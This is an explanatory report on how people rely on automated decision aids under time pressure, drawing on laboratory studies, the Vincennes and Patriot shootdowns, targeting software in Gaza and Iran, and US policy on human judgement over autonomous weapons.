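When the advice came first, time pressure made people much more likely to follow bad advice, meaning a wrong or inferior medicine. Yet their score fell by only three percentage points, compared with 15 without any aid. The hurried participants had become much worse at the puzzles, so relying on a fairly good aid was a sensible way to compensate. How often people followed bad advice is therefore a misleading measure, on its own, of the aid's value under time pressure, because the aid prevented most of the drop in score.

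The average combines participants who performed differently. Swaroop and colleagues divided them into halves by how often they followed bad advice. With or without the timer, the half that followed it less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without an aid. The other half did not reliably beat both. People's tendency to follow bad advice was fairly stable from the first ten minutes to the last ten, but personality questionnaires barely predicted it.

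The first experiment, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure, and those who had worked under pressure kept hurrying after it was removed, which weakened the comparison. A crew may likewise keep checking too quickly after an attack, even when there is time to look properly.

Time pressure can make a human-machine team more accurate. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they were in a hurry. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly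 reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it did.

These results make sense if people in a hurry overturn fewer of the machine's right answers (a) and catch fewer of its errors (c). Suppose an unhurried person overturns 10% of the right answers and catches 60% of the errors, while the same person in a hurry overturns 2% and catches 20%. If the machine is right 95% of the time, hurrying raises final accuracy from 88.5% to 94.1%. If it is right 60% of the time, hurrying lowers final accuracy from 78% to 67%. In the first case, the hurried person does better because they overturn fewer right answers, though the machine alone would be slightly more accurate, at 95%.

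But time pressure doesn't always make people follow the machine more. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. One explanation that fits both sets of results is that people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer came first, whether it was the machine's or their own.

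Research on baggage screening supports the idea that it matters whether the aid's advice comes before or after the person's own assessment. In two experiments described in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. The shorter time made their decisions worse, and an aid reduced this loss only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even then, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. A later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), had people search a picture for a target. A reliable aid removed the harm done by time pressure, but the person and the aid together again did worse than the aid alone.

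Planning may differ from these yes-or-no tasks. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions in a simulated strike and cut the time available towards the end. The planners then used the automation significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. This suggests that people under time pressure may use a tool more without handing it the whole decision.

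### Experts with a ten-second countdown

Most people in these experiments had no professional skill at the task, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time with an AI's estimates to look at. In each session, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

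The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, reducing their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they didn't. The experts also gave the AI's estimate somewhat more weight under time pressure.

The results look less favourable for the decision that depends on the estimate. A common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of 560 aided estimates, 29 moved from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. Changes from right to wrong made up 7% of the estimates both with and without the countdown. An aid can therefore reduce the average error while causing more wrong decisions than it prevents among the cases where people change sides.

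The harmful changes were further from the truth under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points on average compared with 19.4 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had 19 cases and a wide spread. Some of the 67 changes may not have been due to the AI, since experts often give a different estimate when they see the same image again. A third session without the AI would have shown how many.

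More experienced professionals relied on the AI less. This is encouraging only if they resisted its errors more than its good advice, which overall reliance doesn't measure. Professionals who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a crew's confidence in an assisted decision may partly reflect the AI's agreement.

### When there is nothing left to check

People deferred to a machine far more often in an experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In a simulated drone mission, 135 people saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their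 answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72% of trials, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time. They had no deadline for answering, so time pressure doesn't explain why they deferred. The experimenters had also reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

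The rough calculation implies that the West Point cadets gave way in about a fifth of disagreements. Their training may explain part of the difference from Holbrook's participants, but so may the evidence they had. The cadets could compare an aircraft's shape with a guide. Holbrook's participants saw a symbol only briefly, so they had to weigh an uncertain memory against the robot's confident answer. Those who kept their answers had been more confident in them to begin with.

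A warship's officer may be able to check the machine by looking at the original radar track, listening to a radio call or asking another ship. But if the display shows only the word "hostile" and a few seconds remain, the officer is closer to the situation of Holbrook's participants. Time pressure can put the officer in that situation without changing anyone's attitude to machines, because nobody has time to look at the other evidence.

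### When the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

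On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Both results can come from the same experiment, so a supplier can truthfully advertise that its software improves human decisions even when the software alone would have done better.

The average matters less than whether the people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the pair tended to outperform either one alone (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

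One research team's results illustrate the split well, because the team used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. The AI misclassified 27% of the bird pictures, so participants must have corrected at least 63% of those errors for the pair to reach 90%.

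Two common remedies, explaining the AI's answer and displaying its confidence, did not significantly affect how well the person and the AI performed together. Performance did depend on the type of task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they chose from a fixed set of options, but may have done better when they created something new. More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to the person, so the findings mainly concern what armed forces call a human in the loop.

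The results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not analyse time pressure as a separate factor. The AI systems are also several years old. Since 2023, machines have overtaken people at many more tasks, which puts those tasks in the group where a human check tended to harm results rather than help. A decision about using a human check in a military task should therefore rest on how the crew and the machine compare on that task, with the information and time each will have.

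A crew can judge a particular contact better than a machine that is more accurate overall. Suppose that software classifies radar tracks better than any officer, but one officer has just heard on the radio that a damaged friendly jet is returning without a transponder. That officer has information about the contact that the software lacks. But an officer who checks a calculation such as an intercept course, with no extra information and less time, will probably make a good answer worse.

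### From volunteers to trained crews

The formula and the need for independent evidence apply to trained crews as much as to anyone else. The order in which answers appear also seems likely to affect trained crews, because in a hurry they still have to start from some answer. Klein found that experts usually test one option at a time. This makes the effect more plausible, because an air-defence officer who sees the machine's answer first may test that answer instead of forming one.

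The percentages should not be carried over to qualified crews. A qualified crew knows the task, trains with the equipment and may have seen it fail. Its members can question one another, which may help or spread a mistake. The cadets are the closest in profession to the people who will use these systems, but they were about 22 years old and matching shapes in a classroom exercise, so their results are weak evidence of how an experienced watch team would perform.

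Real consequences could make people more careful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of an unreliable aid. When more money was at stake, they rejected wrong advice more often and were more willing to pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. A crew whose lives depend on the answer has a stronger incentive to check it, but an incoming missile limits the time they have to do so.

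People may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The aids in these experiments were often wrong: half the time at West Point and about 40% of the time for the best medicine in the alien task. An operational system should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. So c may fall as p rises, and a crew that caught most errors in a test with many of them could miss one that occurs after weeks of correct answers.

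A fall in the share of machine errors that crews catch when time is short would be hard to detect. To estimate that share within ten percentage points, researchers would need to observe about 100 errors. If the machine is right 99% of the time, they would have to watch about 10,000 decisions to see that many, unless they planted errors. They would also have to do this separately for crews with ten seconds and crews with a minute.

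## What happened when people and machines shared decisions in real operations?

Few of the decisions crews make in combat leave a public record. Most of those that do ended in disaster, because a crew that rightly overrules a machine seldom prompts an inquiry. Records of disasters can show where a mistake began and why nobody stopped it, but not how often people and machines go wrong together.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

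On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis equipment had recorded radar data and operators' button presses, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare what the equipment showed with what the crew remembered. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the comparison minute by minute.

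At 06:47 Greenwich time, the cruiser's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it an unknown aircraft, assumed to be an enemy, as standing orders required for aircraft leaving Iran. By 06:50, the sailor responsible for identification had seen on his display a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. Another operator then labelled it "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain.

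The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment kept requesting codes from the area around the airport. He had to move that area by hand to follow the airliner, and he left it where it was for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from the airport to the ship, where it would have appeared to belong to the airliner.

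At 06:51 the ship's crew told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, provided they warned it first. They called it several times on military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. Rogers did not fire at 20 miles, because the crew had detected no radar signals from a fighter. But from about 15 miles, a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later.

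| | Recorded by the ship's equipment | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height just before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | One code, in a mode that civilian and military aircraft share | Also a military code linked to F-14s |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Leaving its route to attack |

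The crew reported the aircraft's height correctly until it was about 15 miles away, so the false reports reached Rogers only in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. Some of the crew's memories come from after his decision. One supervisor recalled a height of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it. But several people remembered hearing before the launch that the aircraft was descending, so the crew probably did make the false reports.

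Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The official record contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement. Aegis supplied heights, speeds, positions and codes. The crew concluded from one stray code that the aircraft was an F-14, and then reported a descent that Aegis did not show.

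### Why the crew believed it

The crew's expectation of an attack explains the pattern of these mistakes better than stress does. Noise and fear might make people misread a number in either direction, but nearly every error on the Vincennes made the aircraft look more like an attacker. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

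Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how experienced sailors could have reported a descent while their displays showed a climb. They attributed it to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously changes the facts to fit. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer might have called out distances that others heard as heights, or swapped the two numbers on his display. Either slip would explain one false report more easily than a series of them. Three other sailors supported his account, but they may only have been repeating what they heard him say.

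Stress probably made the mistake harder to catch. The cruiser was turning hard at 30 knots because one of its guns had jammed, loose equipment was falling, and the lights on the large screens flickered. The officer at the main air-defence console had little experience in the job and kept pressing the wrong buttons while trying to select a missile. Meanwhile, another operator pressed a request button more than 20 times, waiting for his authorisation. The officer found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

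The displays made matters worse. Rogers was following the gunboats on large screens that could not show changes in an aircraft's altitude. Smaller console displays did show them, and his chief adviser on air defence had one in front of him but didn't look at it. The adviser later said he had "no reason to doubt" the sailors who gave him the reports. Rogers had waited more than a minute after the aircraft passed 20 miles, long enough for someone to read its altitude from a console. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have given Rogers a reason to question the reports he was hearing.

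Rogers may also have created some of the pressure himself. ADST (2014), an American archive of diplomatic history, writes that the Vincennes was pursuing the gunboats inside Iranian waters. If he had kept his distance from them, he would have had more attention for the airliner and less reason to expect an air attack. Fogarty's account is more favourable to him. It says that the boats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter, two had turned towards the American ships, and Rogers had permission to shoot. Aggressive command helps explain why he was in a gun battle, but not why a sailor reported a climbing aircraft as descending. It also fits poorly with his decision to let the aircraft come well inside 20 miles.

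Fogarty found no negligence and called the decision to fire prudent, given what Rogers had been told. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computers. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single report would have settled the matter, because an attacker could fly along an airway, use a civilian code or stay high.

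Crowe is right that none of those signs proves an aircraft harmless. But if a crew can dismiss each one as a disguise, an airliner's pilot can prevent an attack only by answering the radio or turning away, and the pilot of Flight 655 was probably busy with the climb and air traffic control. The original label had the same fault because it prejudged the question the crew had to settle, in a region with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Crist promised to have that rule corrected.

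The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, was tracking the same aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense records that the Sides's captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would pass far from his ship and was not using a fighter's radar. Two of his sailors took it for a flight carrying pilgrims. The captain's decision was easier than Rogers's, since the aircraft was not heading for the Sides. Still, people with less reason to expect an attack reached a sounder judgement from much the same signals.

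### The Patriot batteries, 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. This time the mistake began with the equipment. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, investigated how the Patriot performed in the war and published a summary of its classified report.

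The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The system wrongly classified the friendly jets as attacking missiles. The summary mentions both types but doesn't make clear which aircraft was mistaken for which. This kind of error is especially dangerous because a crew that believes it sees an incoming missile has little reason to ask whose it is, as it would have to with an unknown aircraft.

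A transponder system called Mode IV should have protected the jets. When a battery sends a coded signal, a friendly aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. The board found that Mode IV had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. If a battery mistakes a jet for a missile and the jet's reply fails, the lack of a reply doesn't reveal the mistake, because a missile wouldn't reply either.

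The operators in the batteries played a limited part. According to the Defense Science Board, the procedure was largely automatic and their training had taught them to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions overhead.

With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even excellent software would produce mostly false alarms. About 60 batteries were monitoring the sky, and the board estimated that they could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million sightings and the software mistook one in 100,000 for a missile, it would produce 20 false missile warnings, more than twice the number of real missiles. An operator who believed the warnings would usually be wrong.

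The automation did the job it was designed for. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews that hesitated longer might have let one through. When attacks are infrequent, operators can give each missile more attention, but they don't get more time to respond before it arrives. The summary doesn't give the number of seconds the crews had in the two shootdowns, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful operator could have prevented them.

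The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control would have helped only if operators had other information to check the label against, and often they had none. The board had expected batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships to share their data, but found that they lacked the communication links and the means to match one radar's tracks with another's. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak connection even to its own headquarters. The board therefore also called for a repaired Mode IV, a better shared picture of the sky and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

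In a third incident, a person made the mistake. Fox News reported that a Patriot wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response. The pilot's side believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system. Neither the battery nor the fighter could reliably recognise its own side, so replacing the software's judgement with a person's would not by itself have solved the problem.

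### Targeting software in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used programs called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early press reports, people had only seconds to review each of Lavender's suggestions before a strike. The Israeli military denied that machines chose its targets and said that analysts examined each one independently. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports about review times probably wrong. Citing later reporting from 2024, they write that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target.

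The early reports place the crucial human decision with analysts, who fail to check the software's output, while the later reports place it with a commander, who has already decided how much certainty is enough. Suppose the software scores people by how likely they are to be combatants. With a strict threshold, it might flag 1,000 people, about 95% of them correctly, which leaves 50 wrongly flagged. With a looser threshold, it might flag 5,000, about 80% of them correctly, which leaves 1,000 wrongly flagged. A commander who chooses the looser threshold accepts 950 more errors before analysts review any files.

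Both versions could also be partly true, because a looser threshold produces more names for the same staff to review. Analysts with 100 working hours a day can spend an hour on each of 100 names, or two minutes on each of 3,000. Even a long review won't correct the errors if analysts only check that the score is high enough.

To choose between these explanations, or to test the early reports and the denial, outsiders would need to know how long reviews took, how often analysts rejected a suggestion and how many of the accepted targets were wrong. Kahn and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they discuss it in a footnote and base their view on one article.

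### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces used AI from the first day. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir runs. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Air Force Times also reports that Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Klare (2026) notes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials confirmed that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. How people used its output in particular decisions is much less clear.

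Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and checking that each one served the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of this took minutes, people familiar with a Pentagon review told Bloomberg, as cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Democracy Now! quoted Trump administration figures that put the total at 11,000 by the 32nd day. These figures show how much checking the staff had to fit in, but not how long anyone spent on a target, because teams can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance.

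On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The mistake developed over nearly a decade. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and painted walls in 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main target database. Others reviewed the building in later years without correcting that database, so planners in 2026 still had it listed as a military site.

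### Did AI contribute to the school strike?

Officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error probably was, Gizmodo reported. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation later told Bloomberg that the causes included old intelligence, outdated images, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it had not. No member of the civilian-harm team had reviewed the site.

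These accounts are compatible. Zee News reported that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. The software passed on a wrong record, and people took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound. This is an error of omission, the less visible form of automation bias. The case may be unusual because the staff seem to have relied on a check that the software was not built to make. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies".

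The company has an obvious interest in blaming the data. After the strike, it added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, so a check of this kind was feasible. It might have saved the school if the software could have accessed the analyst's note from 2019 or a recent image, but nobody has said publicly whether it could.

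A legal justification that software drafts from the same database would not help either. If the database lists a school as a naval base, the draft can give sound legal reasons for attacking a naval base even though the target is a school. A hurried reviewer then sees a target, a recommended weapon and a justification that all agree, although all three rest on one old entry. It is not public whether Maven drafted such a justification for the school.

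Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the school strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Bad intelligence and poor checking were deadly before Maven, so the school strike can be explained without AI. But when targeting is faster, errors in the records lead to more mistaken strikes. If one target record in 500 is dangerously out of date, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit such a site about once in ten days, while one that strikes 1,000 will hit two a day unless it checks them better.

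Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's work. The law also considers what care the attacker took, so the missing checks matter as much legally as the wrong record.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reported, and a Pentagon official said in October that the inquiry was still ongoing. In late November the government had still not named the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic. There is therefore no public official finding that AI contributed, though anonymous officials have consistently said that people's reliance on it did.

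The US Army investigated another failure of the war's first days, an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that defences stopped most of the weapons in that attack but never detected this drone. It appears, then, that no one had the chance to approve or veto an engagement. The investigators concluded that the Army had made every effort to prevent the deaths, while a surviving officer complained to Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against drones. Nothing in the published account links the failure to AI.

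### An AI tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

The best-known claim of success from the war is about a tool that warns crews but doesn't choose targets. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 about a system his staff had put together on the war's first day to help drones and crewed aircraft avoid Iranian threats.

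The tool converts Top Secret intelligence about threats for crews who need it but work at the lower level of Secret. People used to convert the information and pass it on, which took 20 to 30 minutes. Nine crew members now use AI "bots" that do it in two or three seconds. People remain on the loop but no longer handle every message. An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 125 kilometres in 25 minutes, so before, a crew might have learned of a missile battery only after flying past it or into its range.

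Conley told the senators that his command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but he gave no number. Saved aircraft are harder to count here than with Auto-GCAS, because an aircraft that changes course after a warning might have got through anyway if the battery had not seen it, had not fired or had missed. A fair test would compare losses per flight with and without the warnings, over equally dangerous routes.

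Even so, the claim is plausible, because the delay was long, the danger moved, and the tool left the crew to decide what to do. Its errors also do less harm than those of a targeting system. A false warning usually leads to a detour. A missed warning leaves the crew no worse off than before, unless they have come to treat silence as a sign of safety, as the planners did with Maven. The tool could also release a secret that it should have withheld, and Conley's public testimony did not cover how often that happened.

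### Who made the mistake, and who could have caught it?

On the Vincennes, the crew introduced the error by giving Captain Rogers the wrong altitude when the equipment had the right one. He relied on a colleague's report without seeing the data. This was a little like Überlingen, where the Russian crew followed a controller's instruction over the opposite one from their collision-avoidance equipment, although they knew about the conflict and Rogers did not.

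The Patriot operators and the planners of the Minab strike both failed to stop errors that had started elsewhere, but the planners had a much better chance of doing so. A Patriot operator had a wrong label, an unreliable transponder system and perhaps no one to ask. The planners could have found commercial satellite images that showed a school. The Minab failure is therefore much stronger evidence that people neglected a check they could have made.

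Their deadlines differed too. The airliner was approaching the Vincennes at about six miles a minute, and a Patriot crew has only until the missile arrives. The school wasn't moving, but planners were short of time because commanders wanted an overwhelming attack on the first day. There can be good military reasons for that, such as striking before the enemy disperses, but they apply less to a fixed building than to a mobile launcher. Leaving one doubtful building for the next day would have risked far less than a ship does by holding fire when it may be under attack.

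How confidently investigators can assign blame depends on what the equipment recorded. Without the tapes from the Vincennes, they would have had to rely on four sailors who agreed, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending. Crowe's first public account, given before the investigation, was close to the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, and he was wrong on all three points. The Defense Science Board found that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot shootdowns.

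The public record on Gaza contains too little detail to show whether analysts failed to check the software, commanders set the threshold too low, or both. The record on Iran is fairly detailed about one building but contains almost nothing about the thousands of other targets US forces struck with the help of the same system. No published figure shows how many of those targets' records were also out of date, or how often a person noticed in time.

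## How can the human part be arranged so that judgement still counts?

A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the school in Minab, because people already took part in that decision. They had no current record of the building and no reason to look for one. Whether a person's judgement affects the result depends on when they exercise it and what they know then. US rules leave most choices about that timing and information to designers and commanders.

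### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this standard without approving every shot, by choosing the weapon, area and time and letting the weapon select targets within those limits. Just Security points out that the quoted phrase has no agreed definition, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping it from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

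The directive is more exact about limits. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operator intended, it must stop or ask for further input. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. If a pilot orders a drone to shoot down four fighters already on the radar, the drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, but it becomes an autonomous one if the order covers any fighter of that type.

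Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vessels against missile attacks are exempt from this review, and since 2023 so are those that defend drones.

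The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover the planning tools in the DASH trials, even though such tools can determine which targets a commander ever considers. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover much more of the software that advises people.

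Even officials get the directive wrong, and people who believe that a stricter rule already exists have little reason to ask for one. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects that mistake. In June 2026 a Defense Department official cited the directive as maintaining that an operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

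### Changes in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive, but no updated version had appeared publicly by early December. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that remain controllable, which means that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It doesn't specify how much time people should get to do this.

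Congress may put the directive's phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires only that the design *allow* such judgement. A system with a veto button that nobody has time to press might satisfy the directive's wording but would arguably violate the Senate draft. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), committee staff from both chambers were still negotiating the wider defence bill in mid-November, and the bill expires on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

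Stricter wording would still need people to apply it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that helps staff learn the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

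### International commitments

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration calls for training so that people who use or approve military AI understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias, and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

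Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The UN wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but countries still disagree about what counts as such a weapon, Just Security reports. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) says the UN's group of government experts has replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the new wording, each government decides what a given context requires.

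Australia's coalition partners use three different policy wordings between them, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In a joint operation, crews looking at the same radar picture could therefore be working to different rules about what a person has to decide.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The agreement may still matter politically, but "involved" could mean that a person approves each shot, which would be stricter than Directive 3000.09, or only that a person switched the system on.

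### Setting limits before the fight

A commander who can't judge each shot in time can decide beforehand what the machine may do, where and for how long. Auto-GCAS already works like this. Its designers agreed with pilots in advance on when the software should take over. Setting limits for weapons is harder because the commander has to foresee who else might be in the area.

How long permission to fire lasts can matter as much as the accuracy of the software. Suppose six friendly or civilian aircraft cross a patrol area each hour, and a drone's software mistakes one in 50 of them for an enemy fighter. If the pilot permits the drone to fire for ten minutes, one of these aircraft will cross on average, and the risk of a mistaken shot is about 2%. If a commander gives the same permission for 12 hours, 72 will cross on average, and the drone will fire about 1.4 mistaken shots on average.

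An order that lasts only ten minutes can expire just before an enemy arrives, when the pilot is too busy to renew it or jamming has cut the radio link. The commander has to decide whether the drone should then hold fire, which protects friendly aircraft, or continue to fire, which protects whatever the drone is defending.

Limits can also protect particular aircraft. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft. A ship could apply a stricter test before firing at anything in such a corridor while its carrier's jets are landing. Officers could work out that test calmly, hours before an attack. An enemy who discovered the corridor could fly missiles along it, so the crew would have to change it often and keep everyone informed and the software up to date.

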